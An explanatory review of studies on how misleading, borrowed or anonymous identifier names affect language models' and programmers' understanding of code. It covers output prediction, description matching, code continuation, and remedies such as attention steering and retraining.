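Most of the figures so far describe models that answered with little or no reasoning, or small models that anyone can run. Stronger reasoning models do much better. Lam and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on programs with anonymous names, rewritten conditions and useless extra code all at once. The three models got 93% to 100% of the original programs right, and their scores fell by at most 1.75 points on the changed versions. The 17 models that answered directly lost an average of 14 points.

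That test used anonymous names, which remove a clue without supplying a false one. When Lam and colleagues added comments containing a plausible but wrong hint about the output, o3-mini's accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell from 100% to 72% at its high reasoning setting and from 99% to 79% at its low setting, so more reasoning did not protect it. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost only about a point each, though QwQ-32B sometimes struggled to decide. In one case it worked out the correct output, kept returning to the hint, and eventually wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times. None of these studies tested an equally specific false claim in a function's name.

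The newest models in these experiments are from late 2025. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) renamed the variables in CRUXEval with common names from other Python projects, chosen at random so they rarely suited the program. They also tried rewriting the code without altering its behaviour, choosing new inputs, and rewording the instructions to mention data types and errors.

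| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Variable names | 76% | 98% | 94% |
| Form of the code | 76% | 96% | 88% |
| Inputs | 80% | 99% | 97% |
| Instructions | 76% | 99% | 97% |

Renaming lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by less than one point, GPT-5 Nano's by about three and GPT-5.2's by 23. GPT-5.2's score fell just as much when the instructions were new and the names unchanged, so the drop from renaming does not show that it depends strongly on names. It did well only on the published combination of program, input and instructions. Memorisation of the benchmark, which has been public since 2024, would explain this pattern, but Spiess and colleagues did not test for it.

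Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings and told the models to output only the answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model's default reasoning effort is "none", so the 76% is for GPT-5.2 answering without reasoning first. It could well do better with reasoning turned on. None of these studies includes the later models that Qi and colleagues tested on renamed tools, such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

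### When renaming helps

Removing descriptive names can improve a model's understanding of a program. In *Obfuscation Improves AI Code Comprehension?!*, Magyar (2025) asked several models from the first half of 2025 to explain five algorithms written in unusual but correct ways. One program used Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding common divisors, just to check whether one number divides another. Each model explained each program ten times with descriptive names and ten times with single-letter names.

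The models often reported nonexistent bugs when programs had descriptive names. Claude Opus 4 without reasoning did this for three programs, including one that searched for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), and became much more accurate when the names were single letters. The other models without reasoning made the same mistake on one of the three, a statistical calculation, and also improved with single letters. On a program that approximated π, single letters helped Claude Opus 4 with reasoning and Sonar Reasoning Pro but made the models without reasoning worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro explained every version of every program correctly.

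A familiar name may lead a model to expect the textbook version of an algorithm and treat any difference as a mistake. Without the name, the model has to work out what the code does. But in the π program, some models seem to have given acceptable answers only because they relied on the function's name. DeepSeek V3 did surprisingly well with descriptive names, though its explanations were rather vague, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the names were removed. Magyar also tried keeping the names and telling the models not to rely on them, which sometimes helped but could also lead to more false bug reports. The test covered only five programs, so it shows that renaming can help but not how often it will.

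### Steering attention towards the relevant code

Renaming is an awkward remedy because it also removes accurate names. *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) presents CodeSteer, a system that instead changes how a model processes the program. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token influences the result. Many components, called heads, do this in parallel. CodeSteer shifts some of this attention towards the code that affects the output, without retraining the model.

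CodeSteer first uses a program-analysis tool, Joern, to trace how values move through the program. It selects the parts that depend on the input and also influence the output. If `compute_max` also counted how many numbers it had read but never used the count, CodeSteer would leave that line out. It then gives each token in the prompt a relevance p, which is higher for the selected code. While the model writes its answer, CodeSteer replaces the attention A(k) on token k with:

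A′(k) = A(k) · (p(k) + ε)^β / Σⱼ A(j) · (p(j) + ε)^β

The number β sets the strength of the steering, and ε is a small constant that keeps the attention on other tokens from falling to zero. Suppose two tokens have equal attention but one is four times as relevant. If β is 0.5 and ε is negligible, the more relevant token ends up with twice the attention of the other, because the square root of four is two. CodeSteer makes this change only in the later layers, in the quarter or so of heads there that already attend most to the relevant code.

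Rong and colleagues tested four older open models on Java programs. Each question asked whether a statement about the program's output was true or false. The table shows how renaming and steering affected Qwen2.5-7B:

| Programs | Original | Renamed | Renamed, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 76% | 40% | 78% |
| CruxEval-X | 83% | 75% | 85% |

Steering more than made up for the loss. The 40% is oddly low, though, since guessing would give about 50% on true-or-false questions. Malformed output was much more common among the wrong answers than the right ones, so steering may have helped partly by getting the model to give a usable answer. Some of the gain may also be a general improvement that has little to do with names, since Rong and colleagues report no results for steering on the original programs.

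They also tested three other disguises, such as adding useless code. Across all four disguises, steering recovered between 28% and 107% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model and the programs. Prompting the model to focus on the same parts of the code was usually less effective and sometimes made the results worse.

The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so a programmer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply it. The program must also be analyzed successfully, which Joern managed for only 152 of 820 programs that were 300 to 600 lines long. On those 152, the disguises lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.0% to 33.9%, and steering brought it back to 35.8%. Steering did not help when the disguise rewrote arithmetic or reversed the branches of a condition, because the difficulty then lies inside a single expression that the model is already reading.

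Steering had a mixed effect on the model's explanations. In a sample of questions that Qwen2.5-7B got right in every version, it reduced the share of explanations that relied on superficial clues from 10.7% to 2.7%, but the share with an unsupported or invented step rose from 24.0% to 28.7%, the same as for the original programs. The study did not test misleading names separately. One of its renamed functions is `m_00lI1`, which resembles the lookalike names that Le and colleagues used, so the results are better evidence of how well the model keeps track of strange symbols than of how well it resists a plausible but false name.

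## Checking descriptions against renamed code

Output prediction has a single right answer, but programmers more often have a looser question, such as whether a comment or summary describes a function correctly. The closest controlled test of this is Face/Off, a set of experiments in which Shen and colleagues gave models the same programs with different identifier names. The main models tested (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2) date from 2024 or earlier. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, so the comparison between kinds of name matters more here than the error rates.

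### Names borrowed from another program

Shen and colleagues took 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection of code from GitHub in which each function comes with a description by its programmer. They tested every function with its original names and with three kinds of replacement. For a made-up function that counts vowels, the opening lines might be:

| Names | Opening line |
|---|---|
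| Original | `def count_vowels(text):` |
| Similar in meaning | `def tally_vowels(string):` |
| Anonymous | `def func0(para0):` |
| Borrowed | `def find_highest(prices):` |

Borrowed names come from a randomly chosen program, the donor. The donor's function name replaces the function name, its parameters replace the parameters, and its variables replace the variables, in order of appearance. With names from a program that finds the highest price, the vowel counter becomes:

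```
def find_highest(prices):
    best = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price in "aeiou":
            best += 1
    return best
```

The renamed function still counts vowels. Text such as `"aeiou"` stays the same, and so do the names of library functions and anything else defined outside the function. The researchers did not check that the function that supplied the new names did something very different, so a few of those names may happen to fit the renamed function.

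The descriptions could also reveal the functions' original names, so Shen and colleagues changed the names there too. Only 2 of the 600 descriptions mentioned the function by name.

### Yes-or-no answers

Each model saw every function paired once with its true description and once with an unrelated one, and labeled each pair a match or a mismatch. The prompt included one example of each. The table shows how often the models were wrong.

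| Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True descriptions rejected** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43% | 57% | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 31% | 41% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19% | 27% | 29% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12% | 16% | 25% | 41% |
| **False descriptions accepted** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
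| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 18% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 57% instead of 65% for GPT-3.5-turbo with anonymous names, so that figure is uncertain.)

Nearly all the mistakes were rejections of true descriptions, which the overall accuracy does not show. With borrowed names, GPT-4o-mini correctly judged 39% of true descriptions and 97% of false ones, for an average of 68%.

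The models also rejected many true descriptions when the names were unchanged. A programmer's description usually leaves out much of what the code does, and a model may treat the omission as an error. *DocPrism* (2025) gives this as one reason that models given a simple prompt flagged over 90% of functions as inconsistent with their documentation. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate prompts can make models even more critical of correct code.

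This strictness makes the rise in rejections hard to interpret. A borrowed name may lead the model to misidentify what the function does. But a model that accepts a description only above a certain level of evidence will also reject more descriptions whenever renaming removes some of that evidence. This loss of evidence must be part of the explanation, because anonymous names suggest nothing false and still raised GPT-4o-mini's rejections from 23% to 41%.

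The pattern held when Shen and colleagues tried four prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo, varying the number and kind of examples. When the code kept its original names, the model rejected between 43% and 62% of true descriptions, depending on the prompt. Under every prompt, it did worse with anonymous names and worst with borrowed ones.

Llama 3's 18% is the only large figure for false acceptances. Shen and colleagues take it as a sign that borrowed names can make a mismatched description look plausible. That would follow if the false description belonged to the function that supplied the names. The paper's notation implies that it did, but the text says only that the description was chosen at random.

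### Choosing between two descriptions

Shen and colleagues then gave the models two descriptions of each function, its own and the donor's, and had them choose between the two. For the vowel counter, the options might be "counts the vowels in a text" and "finds the highest price in a list". A model that guessed at random would be right half the time.

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
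| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |

GPT-4o-mini scored the same with anonymous names as with the original ones, so the operations, literal text and library calls were enough for it to tell the descriptions apart. Borrowed names leave all of that in place, so a lack of information can't explain why its score fell to 76.11% with them. Unlike anonymous names, borrowed names contain words that fit the wrong description. GPT-3.5-turbo is a less clear case, because its score fell 11 points with anonymous names alone.

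Borrowed names might have lowered GPT-4o-mini's score in another way. They clash with the code around them, and this mismatch might have led the model to guess. Guessing on about 47% of the functions would produce the same score. Shen and colleagues did not test names from a third program, unrelated to either description. Such names would separate the two explanations, because they would be just as confusing without suggesting either answer.

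Their experiment on summaries contains a similar comparison, however. The models wrote one-sentence summaries of functions with borrowed names, and the researchers measured how much the wording overlapped with various descriptions. A baffled model would have no reason to drift towards the donor's description in particular. The summaries did resemble it more than they resembled a random description, though they were still closest to the function's own. False suggestions are therefore the better explanation. Output prediction shows a similar difference between misleading and meaningless names, at least in the small reasoning models that Le and colleagues tested in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*

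The forced-choice results also help explain the yes-or-no results. With anonymous names, GPT-4o-mini rejected 41% of the true descriptions in the yes-or-no test, but chose the true description 99% of the time when it was paired with an alternative. Most of those rejections must therefore have come from a strict standard for answering yes rather than a failure to identify what the function was about.

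Choosing between two unrelated descriptions is easy, though, because a model needs only a rough idea of the topic, which a single library call might provide. The test does not show whether the same models could tell "keeps the earliest copy of each item" from "keeps the latest copy", a detail that a name such as `remove_duplicates` does not specify.

Code search is a harder version of the task because the search engine has to find the right function among many. Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3, which converts text and code into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. A search scored 1 if the right function came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. Replacing the original names with anonymous ones lowered the average score from 0.91 to 0.72, and replacing them with borrowed ones lowered it to 0.47.

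### Continuing a misnamed program

False names can also affect the code that a model writes. Shen and colleagues tested code continuation with HumanEval, a public set of short Python problems. They left out each problem's English description and supplied only the function's opening line and the beginning of its body. The table shows the percentage of finished programs that passed the tests.

| Model | Original | Anonymous | Borrowed |
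|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 84% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86% | 89% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62% | 58% | 41% |

Anonymous names made little difference, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them. All four models did worse with names of similar meaning, which the table omits, than with anonymous ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a near-synonym can bring in unwanted associations, whereas a placeholder is neutral.

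One of the problems asks for the mean absolute deviation of a list, which is the average distance of the numbers from their mean. With borrowed names, GPT-3.5-turbo received this:

```
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line calculates the mean but stores it in `even_count`. A correct continuation would average each number's distance from that mean. GPT-3.5-turbo instead wrote code that counts the even numbers in the list, counts the odd ones and returns the difference. It stores the first count in `even_count`, overwriting the mean before it is used, so the one line of real evidence has no effect on the result. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the mean is 2.5 and the distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the function should return 1. The model's version counts two even and two odd numbers and returns 0.

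GPT-3.5-turbo solved the same problem with its original names and with anonymous ones. The success with anonymous names is surprising because a line that calculates a mean could just as well begin a function for the variance, so the model must have had another clue. The paper's illustration shows a sample call with the answer 1.0, which would help, although the text says the tests were withheld. The model may also have memorized the problem, which has been public since 2021. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that memorization could affect their results.

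Shen and colleagues also swapped names in this program, so the function became `mean` and the variable that holds the mean became `mean_absolute_deviation`. GPT-3.5-turbo returned the variable unchanged, and they conclude that it relied on the variable's new name. But a careful reader of the operations would also make a function called `mean` return the mean, so this version is weak evidence of a mistake.

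### Function names and outside names

To find out which names matter most, Shen and colleagues replaced a single identifier in each function and compared the resulting summaries with the programmers' descriptions. They used ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score was lowest when they replaced the function's name, at 16.8, compared with 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable. A function's name appears only about once in its own code, while the average parameter appears three times, so the number of changed words can't explain the result.

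A function's name usually sums up the whole function, which may be enough to explain its influence, but the way researchers score summaries also plays a part. *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2024) found that programmers' descriptions often repeat words from the function's name, so a model can score well by copying them. Replacing the name with a false one lowered the score of Google's PaLM 2 by 3.5 points, while scrambling it lowered the score by only 0.5. For Llama 2 70B, both changes lowered the score by 1.2 points.

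Word overlap is a crude measure of summary quality. When Shen and colleagues randomly shuffled all the tokens in each program, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries still scored 15.0, compared with 18.8 for the intact programs. Its summaries of working programs with borrowed names scored only 12.8. These results suggest that the score depends mainly on whether a summary gets the topic right.

Earlier and smaller models depended on names too. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) showed that renaming one variable from `arr` to `f` in a sorting function made a model suggest the function name `open` instead of `sort`. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that replacing all names in Java code with random strings cut a search score from 70% to 17%, but only lowered a score for recognising duplicate code from 95% to 87%.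 In the search task, the names in function definitions mattered more than those of variables or called functions.

In all the Face/Off results so far, names defined outside the program were unchanged, because a program that calls `json.loads` needs that exact name to find the function. To test such names, Shen and colleagues added a line such as `var5 = json.loads` at the top and wrote `var5` wherever the program used the function. The original name then appeared only in the added line.

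The extra line could distract a model, so the researchers compared the results with programs that had a similar but useless block of code. In yes-or-no matching, moving the outside names lowered accuracy by a further two to four points. The test is less well controlled than simple renaming. The useless block alone cut GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 71% to 56%, far more than moving the names did.

### When nearby code gives the answer

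Names matter less when the surrounding code settles the question. Shen and colleagues tested this with type inference, the task of saying what kind of data a variable holds. Take this fragment:

```
retries = 0
while not done:
    retries += 1
```

The variable `retries` holds a whole number, and would still do so if it were named `var0` or `file_list`. The researchers collected 317 variables from 217 Python projects, using an automatic check to choose ones whose type was clear from the surrounding code. They removed comments and type labels that revealed the type, then renamed only the chosen variable in each case. The misleading names came from variables of a different type.

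| Model | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.5% | 88.3% | 89.0% |

The changes from the original names were small and went in both directions, and none was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did best with misleading names.

Shen and colleagues conclude that names have less influence when local evidence is sufficient. But this test also replaced only one variable's name and kept all the others in the program, including the function's, while the main experiments replaced every name. Many of the variables also had simple types, such as whole numbers, on which the models made few mistakes under any name. Replacing all the local names in the same 317 cases would show which difference matters.

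More extensive renaming can greatly reduce accuracy even when the prompt contains all the information a model needs. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models 188 Haskell functions, along with the types of the functions each one calls. The models had to work out each function's own type, which follows from that information by fixed rules. The researchers then replaced every name with a placeholder, including operators such as `+` and type names such as `Int`. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 90% to 56%, which was still the best of 64 models. With its extended reasoning turned off, it scored 47%.

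These placeholders had no misleading meanings, so the drop shows that the models depend on familiar symbols. Memorization may also have contributed, because the functions come from Haskell's standard library and most models will have seen them in training.

Renaming a single variable can also change the type a model predicts. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) gives an example in which a small model correctly labelled `config` as a dictionary, but answered `Repository`, a made-up type, after the variable was renamed `__tmp0`. The researchers kept altering each program until the model failed, so their results show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

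### Warnings and retraining

One possible remedy is to warn the model. Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt for writing summaries, separately and together. One included examples of programs with altered names and their correct summaries. The other told the model that the names might have been changed and instructed it to replace them with anonymous ones before answering.

These prompts hardly affected the summaries of normally named programs, and they improved several scores for programs with borrowed names. No prompt closed the gap. Even with the best prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored lower on programs with borrowed names than on programs that really had anonymous names. A model that fully followed the instruction to rename everything should have scored the same on both, so these models either renamed badly or were still influenced by the false names afterwards.

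An ordinary program could reliably rename the functions before the code reaches the model. When the model had to choose between two descriptions, this would have prevented nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's extra mistakes with no downside. In yes-or-no matching, renaming would be a bad policy for most code. It would reduce wrong rejections from 61% to 41% for functions with borrowed names, but increase them from 23% to 41% for functions with their original names. At those rates, renaming everything would reduce wrong rejections overall only if more than about 46% of the functions had names as misleading as borrowed ones. Shen and colleagues also warn against treating anonymous names as a general safeguard.

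Training is another possibility. Shen and colleagues trained each of three small models to summarize programs with original names, programs with anonymous names, or an equal mixture of both. The table shows the ROUGE-L scores.

| Model and training data | Original | Anonymous | Borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeBERT** | | | |
| Original names | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| Anonymous names | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
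| Mixture | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| **CodeT5** | | | |
| Original names | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| Anonymous names | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Mixture | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| **DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B** | | | |
| Original names | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Anonymous names | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Mixture | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

Training on anonymous names roughly halved the gap between original and borrowed names, but it lowered performance on normal code by 1 to 1.8 points. Training on the mixture lowered it less and helped just as much with anonymous names. It did little for borrowed names, probably because half of the training examples still had good names, so the model still learned to rely on them.

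Shen and colleagues did not train on borrowed names because names chosen at random give the model nothing consistent to learn. Haldar and Hockenmaier trained CodeT5 on programs with false function names, which raised its score on such programs from 11.3 to 13.1, compared with 17.7 for normal code. Training on scrambled names helped more, raising the score on programs with scrambled names from 11.6 to 14.8.

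Gao and colleagues had earlier tried to remove only the misleading part of a name's influence. Their method, CREAM, has a model score each possible answer three times, from the code without its names (s_code), from the names alone (s_names) and from both together (s_both). It then combines the scores:

final score = s_code + s_both + (1 − α) · s_names

The number α, which the researchers set between 0.4 and 0.8, reduces the weight of a guess made from names alone. Names can still contribute through the combined score, which the model computes from names and operations together. When CodeBERT was used to name functions, CREAM raised its average score on renamed code from 17.9 to 26.1 and lowered it on normal code only from 40.8 to 40.5. This is a better trade-off than training on anonymous names, though the tasks differ. Scores on renamed code were still much lower than on normal code.

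### Names as evidence of intent

A defender of the models could argue that they are right to use names, because a name is evidence of what the programmer meant. If the names and the operations disagree, the operations may be wrong, and a reviewer who ignored the names would describe a bug as the function's purpose. Shen and colleagues accept that neither people nor models should ignore names. They are concerned with whether a reader revises an interpretation when stronger evidence contradicts the name.

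The defence works best for code continuation, because the beginning of a function does not determine the rest, and the function's name is often the clearest indication of what should follow. A programmer who saw `even_odd_count` above a line that calculates a mean might reasonably decide that the line was a mistake and replace it, much as GPT-3.5-turbo did, though a good assistant would at least mention the conflict.

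The argument for trusting names is much weaker when a model chooses between two descriptions of a finished function. A bug might make a program for finding the highest price return the wrong price, but it is very unlikely to turn the program into a working vowel counter. It is far more likely that someone reused old code without changing the names. Even a reader who starts out 95% sure that the names are accurate (odds of 19 to 1) should conclude that they are probably wrong if the operations are more than 19 times as likely under the reused-code explanation. For a complete, working vowel counter, the ratio is far greater than 19.

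The yes-or-no matching test did not let models give the most useful answer, which is that the operations fit the description but the names do not. Some of the rejections may therefore reflect reasonable doubt about badly named code.

### The same mistake in unaltered code

Code with borrowed names is a stress test and doesn't represent real projects. For *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) collected 411 summaries that seven models wrote of unaltered Java code, and had experienced Java programmers check them. About 32% contained at least one false statement. The paper lists "identifier name bias" among the causes of false summaries.

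In one example, a function called `getJobID` takes a job's name and returns −1. The model Granite-20B described the function as connecting to a database and looking up the job's number. Maharaj and colleagues attribute 13.2% of the errors to names and 52.1% to complicated code. The categories overlap, since a model that doesn't know a library will often guess from its name.

Maharaj and colleagues also tested whether models could find the false statements. When GPT-4o judged a whole summary at once, it scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. It scored 0.73 when a system listed the names in the summary, checked that each one occurred in the code, and then asked GPT-4o about the sentences on each name separately.

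Several of the other models often accepted false statements about code that called an undefined function or used a library whose code was not shown, because they guessed what the function or library did from its name. Almost all the human checkers found the cases with undefined functions ambiguous. In Face/Off, relying on names mostly led models to reject true descriptions, because the borrowed names contradicted them. If a model guesses a summary from a function's name, the summary will match the name, so a verifier that also relies on names will tend to accept it.

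## Programmers and models faced with the same misleading names

Misleading names fool programmers as well as models. When a person checks a model's work, the same name can fool them both, and a mistake can go unnoticed.

### Misleading names in production code

Avidan and Feitelson tested nine professional Java programmers from one Israeli company, with 3 to 20 years of experience. They took six functions from widely used libraries, including Apache Commons, and replaced each function's name with `xxx`. For each function, one group saw the original parameter and variable names from the start. The other group first saw single letters (`a`, `b`, `c`), and the researchers then revealed the original names in two stages. Participants had to explain what each function did. They had pen and paper but could not run the code.

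The real names clearly helped with three of the functions. One of these, `indexOfAny`, finds the first place in a text where any of several shorter texts occurs. Programmers who had its real names understood it in 2 to 7 minutes, while those who began with letters took 12.5 to 22. Names also drew attention to details. In another function, which reverses part of an array, a `- 1` leaves out the end position. Everyone who began with letters overlooked it until they saw the name `endIndexExclusive`.

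The group that began with letters gave better answers for two other functions. One was `replaceChars`, whose parameters are `str`, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. It replaces each character in `str` that appears in `searchChars` with the character at the same position in `replaceChars`. Given "hello", "ho" and "jy", it turns `h` into `j` and `o` into `y`, which makes "jelly". Two of the four programmers who had the real names thought that it replaced one piece of text with another, which would leave "hello" unchanged because it doesn't contain "ho". Everyone who began with letters got the function right.

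The other function was `abbreviateMiddle`, which shortens a text by cutting out its middle. Its variable `targetSting` (a misspelling of "target string") holds a number. Of the four programmers who had the real names, one gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer. Again, everyone who began with letters instead of the real names succeeded.

Avidan and Feitelson conclude that misleading names are worse than meaningless letters. However, the letters group saw the real names later, and for `replaceChars` they completed their understanding when the first names were revealed. The design therefore supports a slightly different conclusion, that these programmers may have avoided the mistake because they had studied the operations before they saw the names. The groups were also very small.

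These names were misleading by accident. Avidan and Feitelson did not notice the problem when they chose the functions, and they judged half of the six to have poor names. One reason may be that programmers disagree about what to call things, as *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) confirms for variables and functions. Familiar code can mislead people in a similar way. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) warns that people who recognise well-known code expect its usual behaviour even after someone has altered it. Magyar's models may have made a similar mistake when they reported bugs in correct but unusual algorithms.

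### Guessing from the opening line

Programmers also have to guess what undefined functions do. Avidan (2016), in *The Significance of Method Parameters and Local Variables as Beacons for Comprehension*, asked 11 developers to explain functions from their opening lines alone, which gave each function's name, parameters and parameter types. Some of them did not answer every question.

| Function | What it does | Most common answer |
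|---|---|---|
| `replaceChars` | Replaces individual characters | Replaces one piece of text with another (8 of 9) |
| `nullToEmpty` | Turns a missing array into an empty one | Replaces missing items within an array (5 of 7) |
| `removeElement` | Removes the first matching item | Removes the item, without saying whether once or everywhere (4 of 7) |

The answers for `removeElement` were no more specific than its name. Two developers correctly said that it removes the first match, but Avidan considers this an educated guess because nothing in the opening line indicates it. The wrong answers for `replaceChars` are more worrying for code review, because nearly everyone made the same mistake, so a second reader would probably have agreed with the first.

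### How accurate names help people find defects

In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (2017), Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt measured the benefit of good names by asking 72 professional C# developers to find one fault in each of six short functions. Three functions had a semantic defect (the code ran but did the wrong thing), and three had a syntax error, such as a missing bracket. Each developer saw names written as full words, abbreviations and single letters, such as `request`, `rqs` and `a`.

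Developers found semantic defects about 19% faster when names were full words, at 0.78 per minute versus 0.65 for abbreviations and 0.66 for letters. Name style did not significantly affect how fast they found syntax errors, which a reader can spot without understanding the function. Comments above the code explained the short names, so developers had the same information in every version but had to look some of it up when the names were short.

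The study says little about how many defects people miss, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed to find a defect in three attempts. It also didn't test false names. But it does show why a reviewer shouldn't simply ignore names. Hofmeister and colleagues give the example of a login check, which looks roughly like this with words and with letters:

```
return username == stored_user and password == stored_user
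return a == c and b == c
```

The top line compares the password with the stored username, which is obviously wrong. The bottom line performs the same operations, but nothing in it looks suspicious.

### The same programs for people and models

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (June 2026), Le and colleagues also compared their small models with people. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* supplied the human results. In that study, 50 computer science undergraduates each predicted the output of 12 short programs in 75 minutes. They had pencil and paper but could not use a search engine or programming tools, or run the code.

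Each of the 20 Python and JavaScript programs had five versions, and no student saw the same program twice. The five included one with the original variable names, one with anonymous names and one with misleading names. The researchers took the misleading names from other projects, keeping to one subject per program so that the names seemed to belong together. In a program that calculates a number sequence, the function became `smoothArea` and the variable `n` became `_lastNSecs`.

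The fourth version kept the original variable names but disguised the order of the steps. A function that adds up a list might become:

```
def myFunct(values):
    step = 0
    while True:
        if step == 0:
            total = 0
            step = 1
        elif step == 1:
            for v in values:
                total += v
            step = 2
        else:
            return total
```

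The fifth version combined this disguise with anonymous names.

Le and colleagues gave all 100 versions to seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, four of which were reasoning-tuned (trained to reason before answering). The table shows how often people and models were right. The last column shows how closely the order of difficulty for each model matched the order for people, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

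| Reader | Original | Anonymous | Misleading | Disguised order | Disguised and anonymous | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 39% | 38% | 34% | 31% | – |
| **Reasoning-tuned** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 64% | 52% | 57% | 56% | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 44% | 34% | 38% | 33% | 0.36 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 6% | 4% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 0.30 |
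| **Other models** | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 23% | 12% | 17% | 20% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9% | 13% | 13% | 12% | 12% | 0.10 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12% | 13% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 0.02 |

The models' scores are averages over 21 different prompts, some of which severely limited the length of the answer. Phi-4 Mini got none of the original programs right when the prompt asked only for the output, but got 65% right when the prompt included a worked example and an instruction to trace the code line by line.

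How hard a program was for people was significantly related to how hard it was for each of the four reasoning-tuned models, but there was almost no such relationship for the other three models. Accuracy doesn't explain this difference, since Phi-4 Mini had one of the lowest scores but matched people most closely. Le and colleagues conclude that the same code is hard for reasoning-tuned models and people, while the other models fail for different reasons.

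The match is modest, however, and hard to interpret. The students gave only about six answers per version, 600 in total, so it is uncertain how hard people found any one version, which probably makes the match look weaker than it is. Differences between programming languages may make it look stronger, because people got 46% of the Python questions right and 27% of the JavaScript questions, and the reasoning-tuned models also mostly did better in Python. DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama did not. Calculating the match separately for each language would show how much of it remains.

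### Where people and models differ

A similar order of difficulty doesn't mean that names affect people and models in the same way. Here are the results for each language, with the two most accurate models:

| Language and reader | Original | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **JavaScript** | | | |
| People | 43% | 21% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58% | 58% | 38% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 40% | 45% | 26% |
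| **Python** | | | |
| People | 38% | 53% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 50% | 43% | 42% |

In JavaScript, the students did at least as badly with anonymous names as with misleading ones, so their difficulty may have come only from losing the information in the original names. The two models lost accuracy only with misleading names, so false suggestions seem to have harmed the models more than they harmed the students. In Python, the students did better after either kind of renaming, and the researchers suggest that the original names had encouraged hasty assumptions. However, each human percentage comes from only about 60 answers (47 for anonymous names in JavaScript), so some of these differences could be due to chance.

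People with more than a year of experience in the language, whom Le and colleagues call experts, did best when the names were misleading. They got 56% right, compared with 40% for the original programs. No model showed this pattern. However, the 56% seems to come from only about 27 answers, and a year is little experience for an expert.

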